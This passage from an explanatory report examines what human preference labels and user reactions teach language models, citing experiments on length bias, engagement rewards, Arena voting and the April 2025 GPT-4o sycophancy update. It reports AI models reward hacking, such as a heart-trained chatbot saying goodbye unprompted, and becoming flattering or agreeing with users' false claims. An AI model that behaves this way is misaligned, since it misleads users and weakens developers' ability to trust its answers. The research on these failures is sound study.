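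Human labels clearly reflect style a lot, but nobody has shown that they reflect mostly style. How much they reflect it depends on the annotators, their instructions and the answers they compare. Style's share may well grow as models improve, because when both answers are correct and complete, an annotator has little besides style to judge them by.

### How training exaggerates a small preference

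A slight preference in the labels can become a large change in the model. Singhal and colleagues showed this by training Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta, with PPO on three datasets. The labels came from people in WebGPT and from upvotes on technical questions and answers in Stack. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them from a prompt that asked for an unhelpful answer, and the label depended only on the prompts.

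Training made answers longer on all three datasets. To find out how much of the rise in reward was due to length, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1 both before and after training, a model whose answers grow from 100 to 200 tokens gains one point of reward, even though its answers score no higher than earlier answers of the same length.

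| Dataset and source of labels | Labels favouring the longer answer | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, people | 56% | 100, then 230 | 2% |
| Stack, upvotes | 60% | 203, then 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, synthetic | 63% | 59, then 94 | 27% |

Training on the human labels depended most on length, even though those labels favoured long answers least. Much of this is due to the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted only 61.5 percent of new labels correctly. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. It had learned little from the human labels except length. Across the datasets, reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and when their confidence was high, they tended to favour the longer answer, even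 when that was wrong. PPO then made answers longer because that was the most reliable way to raise the score.

The datasets cover different tasks, so the table doesn't show that human labels cause more padding than synthetic ones. The 2 percent figure is also unreliable, because the trained model's answers on WebGPT were more than twice as long as before, which left few answers of similar length to compare. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, answers averaged 120 tokens and the figure rose to 15 percent, though the total gain in reward was much smaller.

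The researchers then discarded the preference labels and rewarded the model only for coming close to a target length. This reward ignored content but did about as well as one learned from preferences. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the SFT model 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for ordinary PPO, which used the learned reward.

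Length alone doesn't explain this result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight SFT answers, the win rates were only 48 percent on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those of the model trained for length. They suggest that the penalty for drifting discouraged repetition, so the model had to fill the extra space with more descriptive text. They also acknowledge that the judges may have favored longer answers.

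The same thing may happen with tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compared two models from 2023 and found that people judged Llama 2 13B more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human preference data, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

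These models are small or old by current standards, and developers now know to watch for length. According to Lambert, wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce than subtler biases such as sycophancy.

### Can preference training change more than style?

However, after Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack dataset for length, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203. Simulated judges still preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO 57 percent of the time. The upvotes contained useful information besides length, and the model learned it once length no longer predicted the label.

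What a model learns therefore depends on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. Developers can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, so that the main difference is correctness. Lambert also gives the example of a user who asks for a description of the ocean in lower case. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one uses capitals, so the two differ in whether they follow the instruction as well as in style.

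Benchmark results suggest that ordinary preference data can also improve content. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, preference training with the original Tülu 3 data raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 5.8 points. Only one of these, AlpacaEval 2, doesn't check answers automatically, and its score would have had to rise by about 64 points to account for the whole gain. Some of the gains on the other ten could still come from presentation, for instance if a model learns to put its answer where the checking program looks for it.

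Preference training can also make content worse. Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* cites Alibaba's note on its original Qwen models, which says that DPO improved human preference scores but lowered benchmark results. Developers can choose how much of this loss to accept. The team behind Olmo 3, a 2025 model, chose a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over the versions that LLM judges scored highest for chat.

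Lambert illustrates the effect by asking two versions of Tülu 3 70B what RLHF is. The SFT version answers in four paragraphs, while the version with DPO gives a longer answer with a numbered list and headed sections on applications and challenges. Lambert says the two contain similar information, but the longer answer adds a useful explanation of how a model can infer a reward from pairwise comparisons. It also adds a doubtful claim that RLHF uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Lambert's own lecture calls that technique "oddly absent" from RLHF practice.

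Preference training mostly changes style on some datasets, but not as a general rule. The claim fits best when the answers in each pair are about equally correct and a reward model can predict the labels from surface features. Using human labels is not the cause, since training on synthetic labels in RLCD also gained most of its reward through length, and GPT-4o supplied the labels in the Tülu 3 recipe.

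### Why style isn't trivial

Even if human labels did mostly affect style, they could still be worth buying. Lambert argues that people enjoy and learn from the way information is told, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. He attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models to a more entertaining personality and shorter, cleverer answers than other models gave at the time. Style can also make an answer more useful, since a correct explanation does little good if the reader can't follow it. Bulleted lists, for example, annoy some users but make an answer quicker to scan.

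Tone also affects how much people rely on an answer. The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers were paid to look for them, and an ordinary user with a medical or legal question would probably check less. If preference training makes a model more assertive without making it more accurate, its users will believe more false claims. A model that sounds unsure only when it is likely to be wrong would help them decide what to check. Both changes affect whether users end up with true beliefs, even though neither adds knowledge to the model.

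It is hard to change a model's tone without also changing its content. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, an instruction to be cautious and uncertain raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent. When asked how to make sloe gin, Llama 2 warned that this might be illegal and gave no recipe. When it was also instructed to be authoritative, it began to list ingredients and equipment.

Style can affect safety. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites research in which training a model to match a style made it prioritize format over harmlessness and accidentally bypass safety guardrails. Developers who treat style as merely cosmetic could miss such problems.

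### Do human labels add only style to AI labels?

Training on AI labels also affects a model's style, and not always for the better. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that LLM judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of alignment. A developer who switches from human to AI labels therefore still has judges that reward how an answer looks.

People like some of the style changes that come from training on AI labels. Starling Beta, an open model from 2024, ranked ten places higher in Arena's human voting than the model its developers started from. The Starling paper describes the training method as RLAIF. The model's answers became longer, and Lambert thinks the extra length actually helped human raters.

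Character training changes style more deliberately. On the podcast, Lambert described it as changing the training data to make a model funny, sarcastic or serious. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) and *Open Character Training* (2025) both describe using AI-generated data to shape a model's personality. Such work does not need a frontier laboratory, since a research project Lambert advised used models of about seven billion parameters and trained only a small share of their weights.

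If developers can produce a chosen personality without human preference labels, then human labels for style must be useful mostly for finding out which personality people want. An AI judge can apply the instruction "be warmer" to thousands of pairs, but someone first has to discover that users find the model cold or are tired of its jokes. A small sample of human judgments might be enough for that. Developers may need many more for tastes that are hard to put into words, as with the creative writing pairs in *Beyond Correctness*.

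The claim that human preference data changes only style is harder to defend, because human labels can also record values, which are neither style nor accuracy. If a developer uses people's choices to decide between answers with traditional and secular values, like those in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the model's recommendations change. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a judge, it rated answers that fulfilled sensitive requests less favorably than people did, so adding human labels to its own could also change which requests a model accepts.

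However, some filtering of harmful topics needs few human judgments. In his 2023 essay, Lambert pointed out that a developer can take a list of forbidden requests and pair any answer to them with a standard refusal, which is always labeled as the preferred answer. People have to decide what goes on the list, but they don't have to compare answers. Human comparisons are more useful for borderline requests, where it is unclear whether refusing is better.

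Adding human labels to AI labels could make a model's factual content better or worse. In Skywork's relabelling test, unaided people did somewhat better than language models alone on objective pairs, but a newer AI judge might close that gap. If crowdworkers overlook errors in confident answers, adding their labels to those of an accurate AI judge could make the data less accurate. According to Lambert's essay, the InstructGPT model trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences made up more statements than the SFT model. That comparison didn't include a model trained on AI labels, so it shows only that human labels can make content worse.

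The experiments that added human labels to AI labels can't show whether the human labels mainly changed style, because they mostly measured a single overall preference. The higher win rates from targeted human labels in *RLTHF* could reflect better accuracy, clearer writing, fewer refusals or just longer answers. The results for the mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tested are ambiguous in the same way. To show that human labels add only style, an experiment would have to compare models trained with and without them and find a difference in style that people notice but equal accuracy and safety, with enough test questions to rule out a small difference in either.

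Whether human preference data mainly changes style probably also depends on who labels it. A crowdworker choosing between two sound explanations of photosynthesis can add little beyond a preference for one style of explanation. A mathematician who rejects an elegant but invalid proof is judging content, and that label adds information to AI feedback whenever the AI judge would have accepted the proof.

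## What do models learn from users' reactions?

Paid annotators usually judge answers by following a developer's written instructions, whereas users tap a heart or keep chatting for their own reasons, which the developer has to infer. Companies have trained models on these user reactions and tested them in live products, and those tests are the most direct way to check the claim that human data mainly improves engagement.

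### From a reaction to a reward

| Source | What the person does | How a developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed annotator | Chooses between two answers under guidelines | Trains a reward model to score the chosen answer higher |
| Thumbs or emoji | Reacts to one answer, or more often doesn't | Trains a reward model to predict a positive reaction |
| Continued conversation | Sends another message or leaves | Trains a reward model to predict a reply |
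| Public vote | Compares two anonymous models' answers | Trains on the pair, or picks which model to release |

Users know what they wanted from an answer, which an annotator has to guess. But users are often poor judges of whether the answer is true, since many asked because they didn't know.

Most users also don't react at all. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, gets a heart on about one message in 1,000. When a reward model is trained to predict hearts, the other 999 messages count as failures, though most of the users who received them probably had no complaint. Users also give a heart to a single answer without comparing it to another, so the heart may reflect their mood or an earlier part of the conversation.

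Reward models seem to lose little accuracy when they learn from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, removed one answer from each pair and labelled the remaining answers good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3 percent less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on full pairs. However, the labels came from annotators who had compared both answers, so the test doesn't measure the effect of users who don't react or whose reactions reflect a passing mood.

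### Chai's early experiment

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) based rewards on those users' behavior in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. For the chatbot, they fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a small reward model picked the one to send.

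The researchers tried several definitions of a good reply. In one, the user kept chatting; in another, the user didn't press the button for a new reply; a third required both. They compared the resulting reward models in an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions of a product. The figures below are changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Average conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
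|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first row and the other two is probably real. Conversation length was therefore an imperfect guide to whether people wanted to return, even on an entertainment app. It also depends on more than the content of the replies, since adding a one-second delay to them shortened conversations by 3 percent.

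Irvine and colleagues also used star ratings. Users gave the top rating, four stars, to 84 percent of the messages they rated. A reward model trained to screen out bad replies, by predicting whether a message would get at least three stars, lengthened conversations by 9.8 percent. One trained to predict whether a message would get four stars lengthened them by only 1.2 percent, which is within the margin of error.

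### Meta's test with hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts, which Meta calls Love Reactions, partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5 percent higher. The analysis controlled for some first-day activity, but people who already like a chatbot may both react more and return more.

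The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. At one heart per 1,000 messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three used a helpfulness reward model trained on annotators' comparisons and a safety reward model trained on expert labels.

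The A/B test covered at least a million prompts for each version. The helpfulness and safety figures come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95 percent interval for the smaller gain is 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many hearts.

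The table doesn't fully support the introduction's claim that the 28 percent gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 16 percent for the version with the most hearts, but reward scores have no fixed zero, so percentage changes in them mean little. The difference of 0.25 is easier to interpret. If it were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for the moderate version.

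Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their average length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers expected it to improve only tone or style.

Training on hearts also taught the model to say goodbye. People often send a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the most heavily optimized version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

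Chai's label for continued conversation would have discouraged this habit, since it marks the last message of every chat as a failure. It would also penalize an answer that ended the chat by solving the user's problem.

Meta's experiment is strong evidence that training on user reactions can raise engagement, at least as measured by hearts. But it measures what those reactions add to annotators' judgments. None of the versions relied on AI preference labels alone, so the experiment doesn't measure the human contribution as this report defines it.

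### Public votes as a target

Votes on Arena are closer to an annotator's work, but the rankings bring publicity, so developers have a reason to aim specifically for votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

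Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result, even if nobody trains on the votes. For example, if 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average until new votes correct it. If some versions really are better, choosing among them is partly ordinary product development, but the company is then using voters' taste to decide which version is better and should be released.

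Companies can also train on Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received under a third. In their controlled experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They interpret such gains as overfitting to Arena, but a model that does better on prompts from real users may also have become more useful to them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test on unrelated prompts.

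Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience of submitting models prompted the study. They raised the uneven sampling of models with Arena's organisers in November 2024. The next month, the organisers published a policy committing to a consistent sampling rate, but the researchers say they still saw disparities. They credit the organisers with building a valuable public resource and suggest that the problems may have grown gradually, through concessions to large companies.

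### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user reactions was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two postmortems.

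By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt late that night, which is the set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. The combined model also did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it.

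Some expert testers who chatted with the model before release thought it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catch the problem. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they relied partly on the same kind of reaction the model had just learned to attract. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, a flattering model will look good in both training and testing. The testers who had doubts were also giving human feedback, but they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave.

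### How much did OpenAI blame the thumbs?

The first postmortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second is more cautious and gives an early assessment that each of the changes may have played a part. It says that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that this "likely" amplified the shift.

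A small change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. With weights of 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.1 on the thumbs reward, the candid answer leads by 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7, or 0.2 points, so training now favours flattery even though the users and the primary reward have not changed.

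OpenAI did not claim that the thumbs data alone caused the problem. Neither postmortem gives the reward weights, compares the update with a version trained without the new signal, or specifies how much of the primary reward came from people and how much from AI judges. The first also describes thumbs data as something OpenAI already used in training, so the weight given to the signal may have mattered more than its addition.

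Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later work makes a broad effect more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before a message from that user. With no further training, the models' rate of wrongly agreeing rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

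### Do people reward agreement?

Annotators can also favour agreement, even when they aren't talking to the model on their own behalf. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 of Anthropic's human helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the annotator's choice.

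Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators chose, though not always the strongest. Each feature had a modest effect, changing an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers then tested a harder case, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they had a model write thousands of answers supporting the misconception and selected the most convincing. Five crowdworkers compared that answer with one that corrected the user and explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, so their choices partly reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for flattery. They also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and users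 who did might have chosen the correction less often.

The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, had a similar problem. It scored the convincing falsehood above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when an explanation was added, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45 percent of the time. This reward model was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, so the result can't be attributed to human labels alone.

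Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated valid claims from invalid and doubtful ones, which the earlier study mostly did not do. They used an LLM judge to rate how strongly each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The figures below show how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

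| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena votes | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People's preference for agreement was weak, and in all three datasets the two answers being compared most often agreed with the user to the same degree. But Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly when a user was wrong about a moral question or a conflict with someone else, which is one of the cases where agreement does harm. Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, so they have more reason than a crowdworker to want support. In such cases, annotators for Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described earlier, slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. The prompts and answers also differed between datasets, so who was judging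 may not fully explain the contrast.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels. The table therefore shows what a model could learn from the data, but not how sycophantic it would become, because even a small preference can grow in training, as happened with length.

### Does AI feedback avoid the problem?

An LLM judge can reward a model for agreeing with the user if its instructions favour agreement, even though the judge itself isn't flattered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

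The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B on an AI judge's scores. For each of 20 values, one rubric emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the rubrics that emphasised the values wrongly agreed with the user in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained with the opposite rubrics and 37.9 percent for those trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the two kinds of rubric was 0.3 points after 10 steps and was still growing when training ended.

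The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. So the experiment shows that AI feedback can teach sycophancy without new human labels, but not that it usually does.

An AI judge is easier to correct than a population of users, because a developer can't give millions of people new instructions about when to tap a heart. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, and the model selected less sycophantic answers. But a judge that can't recognize a false claim still can't reliably reward an answer that corrects it.

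Sycophancy can also come from other stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92 percent of their level after preference training. Olmo 3's largest increase on a test of agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

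The study gives little evidence about human preferences, although its title suggests they are not to blame. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels for one of the three models, Tülu 3, so that model's results concern AI feedback. During preference training, Tülu 3's score rose from 85 to 92 percent on the opinion test and fell from 51 to 45 percent on a test of whether it abandons correct answers under pressure. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already gone through preference training. If a human taste for agreement shaped the larger models, it could have reached the small models through the example answers. That effect would count toward the total contribution of human labels, even though the small models' own preference training did not introduce it.

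### Does more engagement mean better help?

In Meta's experiment, the version that attracted the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score. That score is a reward model's estimate of annotators' preferences, and users may well know better than annotators what helps them when they want companionship or a bedtime story. But that is a poor defence of a chatbot that says goodbye to someone who has just said hello, and users can't reward accuracy they have no way to check.

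Users' complaints may be more informative than their praise. OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and Chai retained more users by avoiding replies that people wanted to replace than by prolonging conversations. Complaints still need checking, because users can dislike an answer for doing the right thing. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

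They suggest, but had not yet tested, counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding them to that score. The friendlier of two useful answers could then get a higher reward, but a friendly tone couldn't make up for a useless answer. The cutoff would still depend on the judgments of annotators, or of an AI judge used in their place.

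## What have developers disclosed about their mix?

Developers could publish how many of their preference labels came from people and how many from AI judges, but Lambert writes that the exact balance is unknown for the latest models. The public has to rely on short descriptions of training in documents that developers write mainly for other purposes.

### Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model, mostly to report safety and capability tests. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes training in about a page. Anthropic writes that it trained the model on public and private datasets and on synthetic data from other models. It then used post-training to try to make the model an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution. In a separate paragraph,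 Anthropic says it finds crowdworkers through data work platforms to help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

So people label preferences for Claude, but in these passages Anthropic doesn't give the number of workers or comparisons, or mention AI judges. The omission isn't evidence that it has stopped using AI feedback. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, and Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that the company uses the method for its Claude models.

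"Preference selection" also doesn't describe how the workers choose, and differences in how they choose could lead two companies that buy the same number of human labels to teach their models different things. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, because people may favour answers that agree with them. Arena voters, who judge answers to their own messages, favoured such answers most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

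Anthropic gives exact figures for human work elsewhere in the same card. In one biology exercise, five biologists with PhDs worked with language-model specialists for 16 hours. In another test, Anthropic compared the model's RNA designs with those of 57 people. Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI paper was just as exact about preference labels.

The company also trains versions of its models without part of the usual training. A "helpful-only" version has no safeguards, and outside evaluators may test a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training, which planned and ran a simulated covert influence operation more effectively than Claude Opus 5. Such tests show what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Training a version without human preference labels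 would be a similar ablation, but a company has less reason to publish a result about its data than one about a danger to the public.

The training summary seems to change little from one model to the next. Anthropic used the same two section titles, for training data and for crowdworkers, in the card for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi) and found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones. Readers can't tell from these sections whether Anthropic doubled or halved its human labelling.

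### The European training summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data and synthetic data. Anthropic confirms that both the training text and the training images included "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", but doesn't say where the preferences came from.

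Developers report the total amount of text on the form only in broad bands, and Anthropic ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. If the company used a million preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each, they would total a billion tokens, or 0.01 percent of 10 trillion. A hundred times as many pairs would still make up only 1 percent, and the company would tick the same box.

The headings don't separate human preferences from AI preferences either. If Claude writes two answers and a contractor chooses between them, the resulting pair is partly synthetic and partly human. Vendor labels might fall under private third-party datasets, which Anthropic describes only as "covering diverse domains and content types".

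Anthropic may train on a user's chats and coding sessions if the user sends feedback with the thumbs buttons or otherwise gives permission. A thumbs up can therefore bring a conversation into the training data, but that doesn't mean training rewards the model for the thumbs up, as OpenAI's did in the GPT-4o update. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions of the model, but it doesn't say whether that includes their judgments of answers.

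OpenAI's two postmortems on that update disclose more about rewards than either of Anthropic's training summaries. But OpenAI published them only after the update had failed in public, and they too omit the share of feedback that came from humans.

### Open recipes

Some developers release their post-training data with the model, so anyone can count the labels. The best-known of these models were trained with AI preference labels or with no judge at all. Tülu 3 used preference labels from GPT-4o. Olmo 3, from the same institute, uses delta learning, which treats a larger model's answer as better than a smaller model's. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

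NVIDIA comes closest to disclosing its mix. Lambert lists several of its recent models, including Nemotron Nano 3 and Nemotron-Cascade, as trained with reinforcement learning on a mix of human preferences from the data vendor Scale AI and feedback from language models. The company has also released HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, which he calls the largest recent human preference datasets released for models.

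Outsiders can therefore inspect the kind of human labels that NVIDIA uses, and some have trained on them, including Banerjee and colleagues in their budget experiments. Those experiments did not use NVIDIA's recipe, so they don't show how much the human labels add to a Nemotron model.

Contracts partly explain why so little human data is open. Lambert reports that vendors' default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the results as open source, sometimes in the fine print. A developer that wants to publish its human labels may have to negotiate that right before buying them. Many new teams avoid human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead.

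Recipes without human labels are easier to publish in full, so a survey of open recipes will probably overstate how dominant AI feedback is at the leading companies.

Some preference pairs are created without a person or an AI judge comparing the answers. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that condition. The developer adds both poems to the dataset under the full instruction, with the first as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one. A developer could use a million such pairs and very little feedback of either kind, so the human and AI shares of a dataset don't have to add up to 100 percent.

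The table compares five disclosures from four developers.

| Model or method | Who labelled | Amount | Stage | Did the developer test removing the human labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Crowdworkers for helpfulness, a language model for harm | 135,296 human and 182,831 AI comparisons | Reward model | Only for harm, where AI labels replaced human ones |
| Tülu 3 8B, 2024 | GPT-4o | Answers to 271,000 prompts | DPO | No human labels to remove |
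| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users, through thumbs; source of the primary reward not given | Not given | Reinforcement learning | Not in either postmortem |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | People with AI help, then language models | People fully checked fewer than 500,000 of 26 million pairs | Reward model | Yes, on an early version |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 (European summary) | Not given | Not given | Reinforcement learning | Not in the summary |

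Of the four developers, only Skywork tested removing human guidance from a process that combined it with AI labels. The test evaluated a reward model rather than a finished assistant.

### Preferences inherited from other models

Several recent models from Chinese developers were trained partly by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model without needing preference pairs. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with new forms of distillation.

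In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the developer then looks up how probable the teacher finds each token in it. A common version turns the comparison into a reward for each token:

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose a user presents a weak business plan and the student begins its reply with "Brilliant". The student gives that word a probability of 40 percent, and the teacher gives it 10 percent. The reward is log(0.10/0.40), or −1.39, so training makes the student less likely to begin that way. The reward would be +1.39 for a first word to which the student gives 5 percent and the teacher 20 percent.

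In this way the student can learn the teacher's tendency to avoid flattery without anyone comparing two answers. The teacher might have learned it from human labels, AI labels or example answers, and the student's training would look the same in each case.

MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each learned from several specialist teachers, which lets separate groups within a company work on different skills. The developer can set each teacher's weight for each type of prompt. Suppose a conversation specialist learned from human preferences, a coding specialist learned from automatic tests, and the conversation specialist teaches on a quarter of the prompts. Human labels then influence the final model through those prompts, even though the final stage uses no preference pairs. A list of the final stage's datasets would therefore omit this part of the human labels' total contribution.

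Closed models can inherit preferences in the same way. Anthropic's European summary states that some of the synthetic data for Opus 5 came from Anthropic models that aren't on the market. If human labels shaped those models, the labels also had some influence on Opus 5. A complete count of the labels Anthropic used on Opus 5 itself would not include them.

AI feedback can also come as a written hint. The company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In Lambert's simplified account, the model reviews its own attempts during training against a list of common bugs. Where it finds one, it inserts a hint into the text, and training makes the model behave more as it does with the hint, even when the hint is absent. A language model judges the attempts but produces no labels that an outsider could count and compare with human ones.

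### Is human data a moat?

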